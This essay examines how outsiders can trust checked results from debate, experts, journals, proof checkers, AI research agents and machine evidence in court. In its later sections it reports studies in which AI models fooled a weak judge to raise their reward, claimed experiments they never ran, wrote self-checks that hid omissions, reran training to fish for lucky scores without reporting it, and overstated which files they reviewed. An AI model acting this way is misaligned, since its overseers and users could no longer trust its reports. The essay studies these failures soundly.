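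Debate may be more useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. It soon learned to fool the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the model also had to face a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers. The experiment worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing more.

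In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true. They arranged for about half to start with a mistaken view of the subject. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some cases and the false one in others, left accuracy about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing. The gap between the two final scores could also be due to chance, because the groups had only about 90 and 80 people.

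Combining several people's verdicts after a debate, with more weight for confident judges, gave 65.3% accuracy. Letting people discuss the debate didn't help. AI judges had mixed results, and discussion could make them worse. In panels of seven copies of one model, some of which researchers had instructed to hold a false belief, outvoted judges gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern, as Longino's case for critics with different backgrounds would suggest.

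### Judges who can be charmed

The checker in the graph game compares each answer with a coin toss, so a prover gains nothing by sounding confident. Human judges are easier to influence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies, length or a carefully placed first impression. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

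The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so the effect did not come from style alone. Even so, a jury that hears a skilful lawyer against a dull one probably faces the same problem. A court can limit how long lawyers speak, as Kenton and colleagues limited their critic, but it can't make them equally persuasive.

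Courts also can't break most disputes down into points as simple as whether 91 is prime. Whether an alarm firm was careless depends partly on what people may reasonably expect of such firms, and two honest judges can disagree about that even if they agree about everything the engineer did. Referees have the same difficulty when they decide whether a paper's evidence is strong enough for its conclusion.

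Unpredictable questions carry over better to court. Suppose two friends of the accused burglar say he was having dinner with them at the time. A lawyer can question them separately about who sat where and who paid. If they invented the dinner and didn't rehearse these details, their answers will probably conflict. Unlike the checker, however, nobody in court can calculate the chance that liars would pass, and honest witnesses may fail because they have forgotten the details.

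The graph game can be used to test experts. Suppose a fingerprint examiner claims to be able to tell two people's prints apart. A tester can show the examiner unlabelled prints from both people in random order, with only the tester knowing whose each one is. This would show how good the examiner is at the task, but not whether the print from the shop belongs to the accused, because the tester doesn't know whose print that is.

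## When an outsider may rely on the result

A juror who can't read fingerprints can still understand a test of the examiner's accuracy. If she matches 98 of 100 unlabelled prints correctly, he has good reason to believe her, even though he can't follow her reasoning. Most people can't follow the reasoning behind most of what courts, journals and proof checkers produce, but they seldom get to see such a test.

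### Character or track record

Hardwig, who drew attention to the physics paper with 99 authors, thought laypeople should usually defer to experts. He argued that even a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on his illness and diagnose himself. The patient can ask other doctors which specialist is best, but then he relies on more experts. Hardwig did allow laypeople to refuse if they had reason to think an expert was biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He noticed that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can examine a biased colleague's arguments for themselves.

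In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that scientists depend on trust too. *Openness and trust in data-intensive science* reports his claim that trust might be even more important to knowledge than data and logical argument. A researcher gets most of her data and arguments from other people, so they give her good reasons only if those people are trustworthy. Hardwig doubted that peer review and replication caught enough fraud to make this trust unnecessary. The researcher therefore has to rely on her colleagues' character, assuming that they are honest, careful and aware of the limits of their competence. According to *Contextual Trust* (2023), Hardwig called such trust "blind".

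Kappel (2014) points out in *Believing on Trust* that part of Hardwig's argument doesn't need trust. If a patient knows that his doctor knows his wrist is broken, he can infer that it is broken, because nobody can know something false. The harder case is a team whose members have no good evidence about one another's work. Kappel suggests that trust can still give them knowledge, provided they tend to believe reliable sources rather than unreliable ones and stop believing when something looks wrong.

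The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker would require evidence that the particular speaker is reliable. The airport announcement counts against her view, unless evidence about the airport is enough. Hardwig seems right that nobody can do without trust altogether, since whoever compiles a track record might be lying too, but that trust need not be blind. A passenger who has caught 50 planes by following announcements has tested the announcements without learning anything about anyone's character.

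### A novice with two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked what a novice can do when two experts contradict each other. He discussed five kinds of evidence: each expert's arguments, credentials, interests and track record, and the number of other experts who agree with each.

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But he may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered, and Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. It is poor evidence when people can buy a polished performance, as they can in court, or when rhetoric sways the audience, as it did in the detective-story debates.

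Credentials show that established experts think someone has mastered their methods and accepts what they regard as the basic facts. A credential is only as reliable as the field that awards it. A doctorate in astrology, for example, would show only that astrologers approved of the person who holds it. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the real expertise of mental health professionals was doubtful despite their credentials.

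An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman describes a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias need not explain the whole difference, because companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs, but a novice would be right to be more cautious about the companies' reports. Knowing the experts' interests doesn't help when both have something to gain, or when a whole field exaggerates its results to attract funding.

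Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence for deciding which experts to trust. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Patients can likewise see whether a treatment works without knowing why. However, a juror can't investigate an expert witness's past cases, and perhaps nobody will ever learn the right answers to many of them.

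A bad record can also mislead. ThatsMaths' *De Branges's Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture* (2021) describes how mathematicians hesitated to believe Louis de Branges when he announced a proof of the conjecture in 1984, because his earlier announcements had turned out to be invalid. Their doubts were reasonable, but they had to examine the proof to learn that it was correct.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that philosophers should give up on Goldman's question, because assessing rival experts won't reliably give a novice a better-justified judgement. Goldman called his own conclusions "decidedly mixed". When the evidence about two experts is balanced, Hardwig's advice to suspend judgement is probably the best available, though a juror or a patient may not be able to follow it.

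### When agreement is evidence

The number of experts on each side is harder to interpret because experts influence one another. Suppose a novice initially gives a claim even odds, and an expert would endorse it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The expert's endorsement makes the odds 4 to 1 in the claim's favour. How much a second expert's endorsement adds depends on how that expert reached their view.

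| What the second expert does | Odds after both endorse the claim | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Always repeats the first expert's view | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Checks the first expert's work and catches half of her mistakes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Investigates separately and is equally accurate | 16 to 1 | 94% |

Goldman showed that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he would have been less likely to agree had the first expert been wrong. Even someone who follows the first expert only 60% of the time adds nothing if he is just as likely to follow her when she is wrong. A thousand disciples who repeat whatever their guru tells them therefore provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

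The philosopher Boaz Miller proposed in 2013 that an outsider should ask what best explains an agreement. People may agree because they know something, because they share an interest, or because they were unlucky in the same way. Miller thought knowledge was the best explanation when three conditions hold. The participants share standards of evidence, so that they agree on more than wording. Their agreement rests on different lines of evidence. They also have varied backgrounds and interests.

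The agreement that smoking causes lung cancer meets these conditions well. It rests on comparisons of smokers with non-smokers, experiments on animals and studies of damaged cells, and even scientists working for tobacco companies came to share it. But an outsider may not be able to tell whether two lines of evidence are really different. The outsider must also decide whose disagreement counts, which is difficult without already knowing who the experts are.

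The historian Naomi Oreskes defended reliance on scientific consensus in *Why Trust Science?* (2019). She argued that science is reliable because a diverse community of experts criticises claims until its members agree, rather than because scientists follow one special method. In 2004 she had examined 928 abstracts on climate change and found none that rejected the view that human activity was affecting the climate. The number alone doesn't show that the papers were independent, but separate evidence from temperature records, ice cores and the physics of greenhouse gases also supports that view.

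One objection is that scientists have agreed on things that were false. Oreskes replied that in several notorious cases there had been no real consensus. Some scientists objected to eugenics, for example, and continental drift had a better reception in Europe than in the United States. This is a fair historical point, but it helps outsiders less than it seems to. An American who asked local geologists about continental drift in 1930 would have found that almost all of them rejected it, and could hardly have known that their agreement would later not be considered a real consensus.

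Oreskes's book includes replies from other scholars. The psychologist Jon Krosnick pointed to the failed replications in his own field. Many of those findings came from single papers, whereas Oreskes was defending conclusions that a field had reached after long criticism. Newspaper readers, however, often can't tell the two apart. The historian Susan Lindee suggested starting with things people already trust, such as frozen peas, which depend on a good deal of science. This is a track-record argument, and it works best for the science behind refrigeration. A reader may reasonably ask why the success of that science is a reason to trust climate models.

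### Believing a theorem without knowing it

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, asks for more than a good track record. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". Descartes resolved to accept nothing until he was entirely convinced of it, and by that standard Friedman doesn't know the results in OpenAI's October release are true until he has studied them himself.

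Friedman regards Lean as a mechanical version of the sceptic every mathematician has to satisfy, but an unsatisfying substitute for a human one. This is partly because running Lean doesn't give people the experience of trying to refute a claim, which they learn from. For example, someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points will soon see why it can't.

But mathematicians also rely on theorems they have never read. In *The role of testimony in mathematics*, Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen report that many will use a result without checking its proof once several experts say they have checked it. They argue that each additional expert helps because people check proofs in different ways. By Friedman's standard, these mathematicians don't know the result, and perhaps don't know anything they have proved with it. He could accept this, since he is recommending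 a habit of mind, not defining the word "know". But then his standard gives no reason to trust Lean less than a journal.

A journal may well be a weaker authority than personal study. Greiffenhagen notes that a 1935 book listed 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. Personal study is fallible too, since the number theorist Hans Rademacher once produced an argument that seemed to disprove the Riemann Hypothesis.

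A Lean certificate can't explain a proof or answer questions about it, as a human reader usually can, but it doesn't depend on how carefully anyone read the proof. In November Angela Collier, an astrophysicist who makes popular science videos, joked that her own "AI" had solved the Riemann Hypothesis in 250,000 pages that nobody could check. In *When science communicators spread misinformation*, sunshowers (2026) objected that people can check such a proof without understanding it, if they have good reason to trust Lean's logic and its software. Outsiders without a powerful computer must take somebody's word for the result, but dozens of people ran the check on Alpöge's proof, and a false report would have been easy to expose.

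Nobody had yet run Xena's tests on many of the papers in the October release, which is a better reason for caution than the one Friedman gives. An outsider therefore had good reason to trust "checked in Lean" for the Riemann Hypothesis, which had passed the tests, but much less reason to trust it for a paper that nobody had compared with its code.

Whether Friedman knows these theorems matters less to someone who only wants to use one. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) discusses Terence Tao's question about an AI-produced cancer treatment that has a formal certificate and has passed a large clinical trial, though nobody understands how the AI found it. Tao's critics said that a patient with advanced cancer would welcome it. They are surely right about the patient, who needs a good reason to rely on the treatment and can get one from the trial. But a researcher who wants to improve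 the treatment needs to understand it.

### The Surgisphere papers

On 22 May 2020 the *Lancet* published a study of 96,032 people in hospital with covid-19. Those who took hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, malaria drugs that many doctors were trying, died more often than those who took neither. Within days the World Health Organization suspended the hydroxychloroquine part of its own trial.

The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors. On 4 June the other three retracted the paper because Surgisphere would not give independent auditors the full data. The same day, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another covid-19 paper based on the company's data.

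An outsider who applied Goldman's list to the *Lancet* paper on the day it appeared would probably have believed the paper. The lead author was a Harvard professor, and two of the world's leading medical journals had now published Surgisphere's data. But the second journal's approval added little evidence, because neither journal had confirmed that the data were real.

Outsiders could see some warning signs. The paper didn't name the 671 hospitals that had supposedly supplied records, and the researchers had not released their data or code. The paper also reported 73 deaths in Australia by 21 April, when the national total was 67. Anyone could have spotted this error, but only if they thought to look up the official total. Surgisphere said it had put an Asian hospital in the wrong group, and the *Lancet* published a correction that left the main findings unchanged.

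A specialist would notice other signs that a newspaper reader would miss, such as suspiciously similar habits and illnesses among patients on different continents. On 28 May more than 100 scientists and doctors set out these problems in an open letter. From then on, an outsider needed no medical knowledge to see that the result was in serious doubt.

Readers could not tell whether any hospital had sent Surgisphere its records, or that some of the authors had never had access to the raw data. The referees trusted the data, as referees normally do. Hardwig would say that everyone was relying on Desai's character, and they were, but asking a second author to inspect the records would have been a better safeguard than studying his character more closely.

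The retraction removed a reason to think the drugs were harmful but gave no reason to think they worked. In June a large randomised British trial found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths among hospital patients.

### What institutions can publish

After the retraction, the *Lancet* began to require that more than one author access and verify the data, and that the paper name them. An outsider can't repeat their work, but can see that somebody has taken responsibility for it. With Sutherland's files for the Riemann Hypothesis, a sceptic can repeat the check. Juries give an outsider much less to rely on, because the public can often find out what evidence the jurors heard, but not why they believed it.

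Error rates are useful to people who can't judge individual cases. Suppose a journal picked 100 papers at random each year and paid statisticians to compare them with the raw data. If four had serious errors, readers would learn that the journal's overall rate was probably between 1% and 10%, though they still wouldn't know which of the other papers to doubt. The random choice matters because judging institutions by the number of retractions or exonerations would reward those that don't look for mistakes.

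Publishing dissent helps outsiders tell agreement from silence. Appeal courts often print the opinions of judges who disagreed with the majority, and some journals print referees' reports along with the authors' replies. But dissent can also mislead: in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Oreskes and Erik Conway described how a few scientists with industry backing had made settled questions about tobacco and the climate look open. Readers therefore need to know how many dissenters there are, who they are and who pays them.

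Corrections should be quick and easy to find. Lean's developers published an account of the July bug four days after they learned of it, whereas *Science* retracted the arsenic paper 13 years after two groups had contradicted its main claim. An institution that never corrects anything is probably hiding its mistakes or failing to look for them, even though its record may look better than one with a long list of corrections.

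How much verification an outsider needs depends on what they plan to do with the result. *Symposium* (2026), a design for scientific records kept by AI agents, requires each argument to state the decision it serves and what is at stake. In May 2020, the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine trial after an unverified warning of extra deaths. The pause was easy to reverse, and on 3 June the organization announced that the trial would resume. The warning was arguably enough to justify a pause of that length, but it would not have justified abandoning the drug for good.

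## Whether it matters that a machine produced the conclusion

The Surgisphere papers had distinguished human authors and turned out to be worthless. Claude helped Levent Alpöge to find his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, and several independent proof checkers accepted it. Cases like these suggest that people should look at how well somebody has checked a result and ignore where it came from. As an argument, this runs:

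1. A result deserves trust because of the checks it has passed.
2. How well those checks work does not depend on who or what produced the result.
3. People can put machine-made results through the same checks as human ones.
4. So a machine-made result that has passed the checks deserves as much trust as a human one that has passed them.

Gusev and Bernal Neira, who used groups of AI agents in several fields, judge a result by whether it is correct, new and useful, and write that "we can check all three without knowing who or what produced it". Mo draws on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who separated how people discover an idea from how they justify it. The chemist August Kekulé claimed to have discovered the structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists believe in the structure because of the evidence. Mo's modern example comes from knot theory, where neural networks found patterns that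 suggested new conjectures. Once mathematicians had proved theorems based on these conjectures, it no longer mattered that nobody could follow the networks' reasoning.

The argument is strongest for proofs, because a good proof checker accepts almost no incorrect ones. Most other checks let through many more errors.

### When the check lets mistakes through

Suppose a check accepts 90% of sound results, and two producers submit work to it. One produces sound results 80% of the time and the other 40%. The table gives the chance that an accepted result is sound.

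| Share of unsound results that the check accepts | Producer who is right 80% of the time | Producer who is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92% | 67% |
| 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The producer's track record matters a great deal when the check on a conclusion is lax, and hardly at all when it is strict. A lax check lets through more false conclusions, so the share of accepted conclusions that are false depends on what was submitted, just as the share of convictions that are wrongful depends on whom prosecutors charge. Peer review is a lax check, so trust in a published finding rests partly on the author's record and honesty about work that no referee sees.

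In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably AI agents carry out and report research. Scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents received these conditions in advance, and each wrote all 15 follow-ups. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the conditions on integrity. Ninety papers did not match their own code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done.

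Part of the trouble was lenient self-checking, which Lee and colleagues found in 58 of the 64 working records they inspected. In one, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments off its schedule, then wrote a program that checked for completeness against that same schedule. The program reported that all 41 runs were done, despite the omission.

These results don't show that people would have done better, since Lee and colleagues graded no human papers, and a single failed item was enough to fail a paper. Independent teams could fully reproduce fewer than a third of recent human-written psychology articles from the raw data. The agents also differed so widely that knowing which one wrote a paper is more useful than knowing only that a machine did. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity conditions on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed them. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge,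 which may have helped it.

Gusev and Bernal Neira reply that anyone can measure an agent's record directly, and that a measured record is a firmer basis for trust than a human reputation, which people rarely check. This seems right, but the record applies only to one version of a model, so somebody has to measure it again when the developer releases a new one.

### Passing a check without being right

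Referees learned to judge papers by reading the work of human authors. A fluent, technically detailed paper used to be some evidence that its author understood the subject, because it was hard to write one otherwise. But language models can write fluently about experiments that never took place. Developers also train models by rewarding output that passes some test, and a model can learn to pass the test without doing what the test was meant to measure.

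*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes giving two models 3,000 hours each on specialised chips to invent a way of training AI that would match a recent human method neither had seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for speed. Both models began repeating almost identical training runs so that luck might produce a better score. If a useless method has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement in one run, it has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 runs. One model described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. The other model's write-up omitted its own.

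A referee who compared the reported scores with the output files might have found nothing wrong, because the runs had produced those scores. Human researchers do this sort of thing too, as when a psychologist repeats an experiment until it works and reports only the last attempt. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the models' behaviour was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence, but the answer makes no difference to someone deciding whether to use the method.

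Mo's remedy is the observable workflow, in which software automatically records every prompt, run and decision as the work proceeds. Mo cites an evaluation of two automated research systems that found faults such as picking favourable datasets and selecting the best results afterwards. The faults were easy to overlook in the finished papers, and the evaluators needed the logs and code to detect them. Epoch's researchers likewise learned of the fishing from the transcripts. Logs answer the objection well as long as developers don't reward models for logs that look good, which would train the models to produce logs that pass inspection.

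Proof checkers can also accept false proofs, as July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed. But finding a bug in a checker's kernel is much harder than waiting for a lucky training run.

### Months of reading

People can check machine-made results in principle, but they may not have the time. Gusev and Bernal Neira paid $800 a month for subscriptions, and within weeks their agents had produced material for 45 papers and eight programmes of laboratory experiments. Reviewing all 53 at three working days each would take one person about 160 working days.

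Agents did most of the reviewing instead. An agent with no memory of the work examined every result, and agents running one company's model checked work done with another's. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that agents found every known error before any person had looked. In one project, agents built a program to certify bounds on the solutions of optimisation problems and announced certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. A later agent found that the program was accepting steps it should have rejected. Only 188 of the bounds passed a recheck, though none of the others turned out to be false, and a new run certified 203. The episode is encouraging about agents as reviewers, but it can't reveal mistakes that all of them missed, and models tend to make the same errors.

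The cost of AI review is falling quickly. The agents took about 1,943 hours to produce the papers in *Into the Unknown*, and the AI judge took 63 hours to grade them. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well AI finds errors in economists' evaluations of public policies. On papers with a single known error, the best model's detection rate rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. The lowest cost of catching half the errors fell roughly 90-fold in a year. A model with a high detection rate can still raise false alarms, which somebody then has to examine.

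Mathematicians seem to be using AI tools to check their own drafts. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports a search for counterexamples to claims in papers posted online, which found major errors in 6% of 656 papers from before August 2026 but in only 1.5% of 137 from August and September. The improvement is probably real, but it may be smaller than it looks, because if authors and auditors use similar models, the audit will tend to miss the same errors the authors missed.

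A reviewer also has to read the work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the reviews, the agent never opened some of the files, and in about four out of five of those it didn't tell the user. When agents overstated their coverage, they missed planted defects almost twice as often as when they opened every file. A simple program can detect from the logs which files an agent opened, but not how carefully it read them.

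Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts check a random sample of the results that agents accept, and that the error rate be published. Suppose agents accept 3,000 results, and experts check 60 of them and find no mistakes. The error rate is probably below 5%, but that could still mean up to 150 undetected errors. That may be good enough for deciding what to study next, but not for setting a dose of medicine.

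### Nobody to punish

Mo points out that an AI agent has no career to lose if it invents data. Törnberg adds that its operator can copy it or replace it under another name, so even a bad reputation may not last.

The threat of disgrace doesn't always keep people honest, as Surgisphere showed, but we would be worse off without it. Törnberg proposes holding an identifiable person or organisation responsible for each agent, and keeping records of what the agent did and which model it used. The law could also make developers liable for harm that their systems' mistakes cause. It makes sense for developers to bear this cost because they know more about their models' weaknesses than users do and can do more about them. Liability would work best where a court can measure the loss, as in engineering or medicine. It would work less well for a false theorem in an obscure branch of algebra, which may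 waste a few people's time but is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

### The right answer to another question

Proof assistants can prove the wrong theorem, and other software can fail in the same way. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) separates three things in any check: the claim, which the author states in words; the artefact, which the computer runs, such as a formal theorem or a statistical script; and the verdict, which the software reports. Good software gives the right verdict on the artefact, but it can't check whether the artefact matches the claim. Suppose a psychologist's paper says she left out volunteers who ignored her instructions, but her script leaves out those with the lowest scores. The statistics package will then give correct results for the wrong set of volunteers.

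Eigner and colleagues propose fixing the list of claims before any software runs, so that an AI system can't swap a hard claim for an easier one unnoticed. Each tool works from the original wording. An auditor, which may itself be an AI system, translates every artefact back into plain language and compares it with the claim. The auditor also changes one assumption at a time and repeats the check. If the check still passes without an assumption that should be essential, the check never used it.

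A person decides what the claims are, which reading of an ambiguous claim was intended, what to do about each mismatch, and who contributed what when that is in doubt. In a small trial, the system split one ambiguous claim into two readings, refuted one and proved the other.

When AI systems work separately and agree, their agreement is some evidence that a check addressed the right claim, though often weak evidence. The same is true of two separate translations into Lean. Eigner and colleagues go too far when they say that agreement between AI systems is never such evidence, on the grounds that two systems may misread the claim in the same way. Their own rule that each tool must start afresh from the original wording makes most sense if agreement between separate systems is some evidence.

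### Understanding or a track record

If trust required knowing every step, nobody could trust a large computer simulation or Alpöge's 17-million-line proof. Yet some people would say that nobody should trust a machine without understanding how it reached its answer, a worry that the philosopher Paul Humphreys made precise. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes his definition of a process as "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the steps that matter. It is *essentially* opaque if the person, being human, could never know them all. Large simulations are essentially opaque, and so, for practical purposes, was Alpöge's proof.

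Durán and Formanek think that a good record can take the place of understanding. They call their view computational reliabilism and base it on Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman used the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but a good cup from an unreliable machine gives no reason to expect another. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

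They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Tests show that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- Models built in different ways give the same result. For example, researchers compared a simulation of an epidemic that represents individual people with one that represents whole populations.
- Similar simulations have a history of success or failure.
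- Experts judge it to be sound. Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself.

Each source has to be reliable too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends. But someone who insisted on understanding would face much the same problem, since people also get things wrong that they think they understand.

*Beyond transparency* (2025) argues that seeing inside an algorithm can mislead. It gives the example of an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals. On the view the paper opposes, seeing how the algorithm works justifies believing its verdict on a suspect, whereas a reliabilist would reject the verdict because the algorithm is unreliable. This slightly understates the value of transparency, since someone who looks inside an unreliable algorithm may well notice the problem.

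A record's weakness is that it covers only the kinds of case in which somebody has tested the system. Epoch AI compared models' work on its own everyday tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, with the standard it expects of people. The leading models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The following month, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. An open research problem may be even less like anything in a model's record. Understanding how a system works can help people recognise when a new case differs from the old ones in a way that matters.

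*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) argues that a professional such as a doctor or lawyer is justified in relying on an AI system only if the system, besides being accurate, makes its limits clear, lets the user inspect and contest its answers, and takes the user's own knowledge into account. Someone may accept a correct answer after examining the evidence, or merely because it looked authoritative on screen. A reliabilist can accept the point about limits, because a system that warns users of its doubtful answers has a better record on the rest. The demand for inspection suits a lawyer who can look up a case, but it is harder to accept as a general rule because it would rule out relying on many opaque systems that have excellent records.

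### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proved that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They consider systems that either answer a problem or abstain, and they define the properties strictly:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
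- A group of people *trusts* a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system is *human-level* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The main example is the problem of deciding whether a computer program always stops. Suppose a system, A, outputs "yes", "no" or "don't know" for every program it is given. A program, G, runs A on G's own code to check whether G always stops. G then runs for ever if A outputs "yes" and stops at once otherwise.

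If A replied "yes", it would be wrong, so an accurate A must give some other reply, and G then stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore prove that G always stops, but A can't give that answer, so A is not human-level. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the proof to systems that use chance or sometimes fail to reply.

Letting the system give rough probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. If it always finishes, and any probability it gives is within 25 percentage points of the truth, there is still a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time and on which the system always abstains.

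The theorem gives no reason to doubt the answers an accurate system does give, because such a system fails only by abstaining. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The human proof also depends on A actually being accurate. If people trust A by mistake, G may run for ever.

Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior, and a similar trap works on people. Suppose someone asks Alice, who never says anything false, "Is it true that you won't answer yes to this question?" Answering yes would make her answer false, so she won't. The correct answer is therefore yes. Anyone who trusts Alice can work that out, but she can't say it.

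## Machine output as evidence in court

The source of a result matters in court because the court's main checks work only on people. A witness swears to tell the truth, risks prison if she lies, and has to answer the other side's questions in front of the jury. An accounting program can't do any of this. A chatbot can answer questions, though not always reliably.

### The pin on the map

In 2015 a US appeals court had to decide whether a jury should have seen a Google Earth image with a pin on it. The pin marked the place where border agents said they had arrested a man named Lizarraga-Tirado, just inside the United States. He said he had still been in Mexico. The judges concluded that the program had placed and labelled the pin automatically. The hearsay rule applies only to statements that people make, so it did not bar the image.

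Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, discusses this case in *Machine Testimony* (2017). She argues that such a pin makes a claim about the world, and that a jury relying on it needs some way to judge whether its source is credible. A human witness may lie, misremember or speak ambiguously. A machine's output can be wrong because a programmer made a mistake or built in a bias, because somebody entered the wrong data, or because a part has worn out. Roth complains that courts force machine output into categories meant for other things, treating it as hearsay, as a physical object like a knife, or as a mere method behind a human expert's opinion.

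Roth proposes substitutes for the oath and cross-examination, starting before the trial. Independent testers should establish how often a machine errs in conditions like those of the case. The defence should be able to examine the machine and try it on other inputs, and should sometimes see the source code. The prosecution should disclose the machine's earlier outputs and known faults, as it would disclose a human witness's earlier statements. In some cases a programmer should answer questions in court.

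Access to code can reveal faults. When the New Jersey Supreme Court let defendants' experts examine the software of a breath-testing machine, they found an error that could produce a wrong reading when someone gave a third sample. The court ordered a correction in 2008 but accepted the machine as generally reliable. Comparing programs can also help. In a New York murder case in 2016, two programs for interpreting mixed DNA gave conflicting results on whether a sample supported the case against the defendant. The judge excluded the result that favoured the prosecution, and the defendant was later acquitted.

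Reading code is less useful for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so testing is probably the better safeguard. Roth warns in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* that such tools can look more objective than they are.

Some judges have said that confronting a machine is impossible or impractical. Welton (2024) disputes this and sets out which forms of confrontation would suit which kinds of machine. The problem predates software. Roth points out in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* that courts are just as poorly equipped to test information from animals. A lawyer can't cross-examine a sniffer dog, but someone can test it by hiding drugs in one of ten boxes and seeing whether the dog finds them.

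### The shortfalls in Horizon

In 1999, the Post Office began equipping its British branches with Horizon, an accounting system built by ICL, a computer company that later became part of Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to compare their cash and stock with Horizon's figures. If Horizon showed more than they had, the Post Office usually demanded that they make up the difference.

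Some of these shortfalls did not exist. In Scotland in 2015, a sub-postmaster tried to record an £8,000 cash transfer to another branch. The screen did not respond properly, so she pressed the key several times. Horizon recorded £32,000, which created a false shortfall of £24,000. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, watched a shortfall double while she followed the helpline's instructions for removing it.

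Sub-postmasters had to declare that their accounts balanced before starting a new accounting period. Many who couldn't explain or repay a shortfall signed anyway, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself. It often charged people with theft and then accepted a guilty plea to false accounting, as it did with Hamilton.

A change in the law helped the prosecutors. Until 2000, a statute of 1984 barred computer records from criminal trials unless there was evidence that the computer had been working properly. The Post Office wanted this requirement removed because prosecutions could fail on a technicality. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office "got its way" when the Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997 and Parliament agreed. Courts then went back to presuming that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced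 evidence that it hadn't. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up this presumption as "the computer is always right" unless shown otherwise.

A sub-postmaster could hardly show that Horizon was at fault, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of its faults. At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, her lawyers repeatedly sought more information about the system, without success. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

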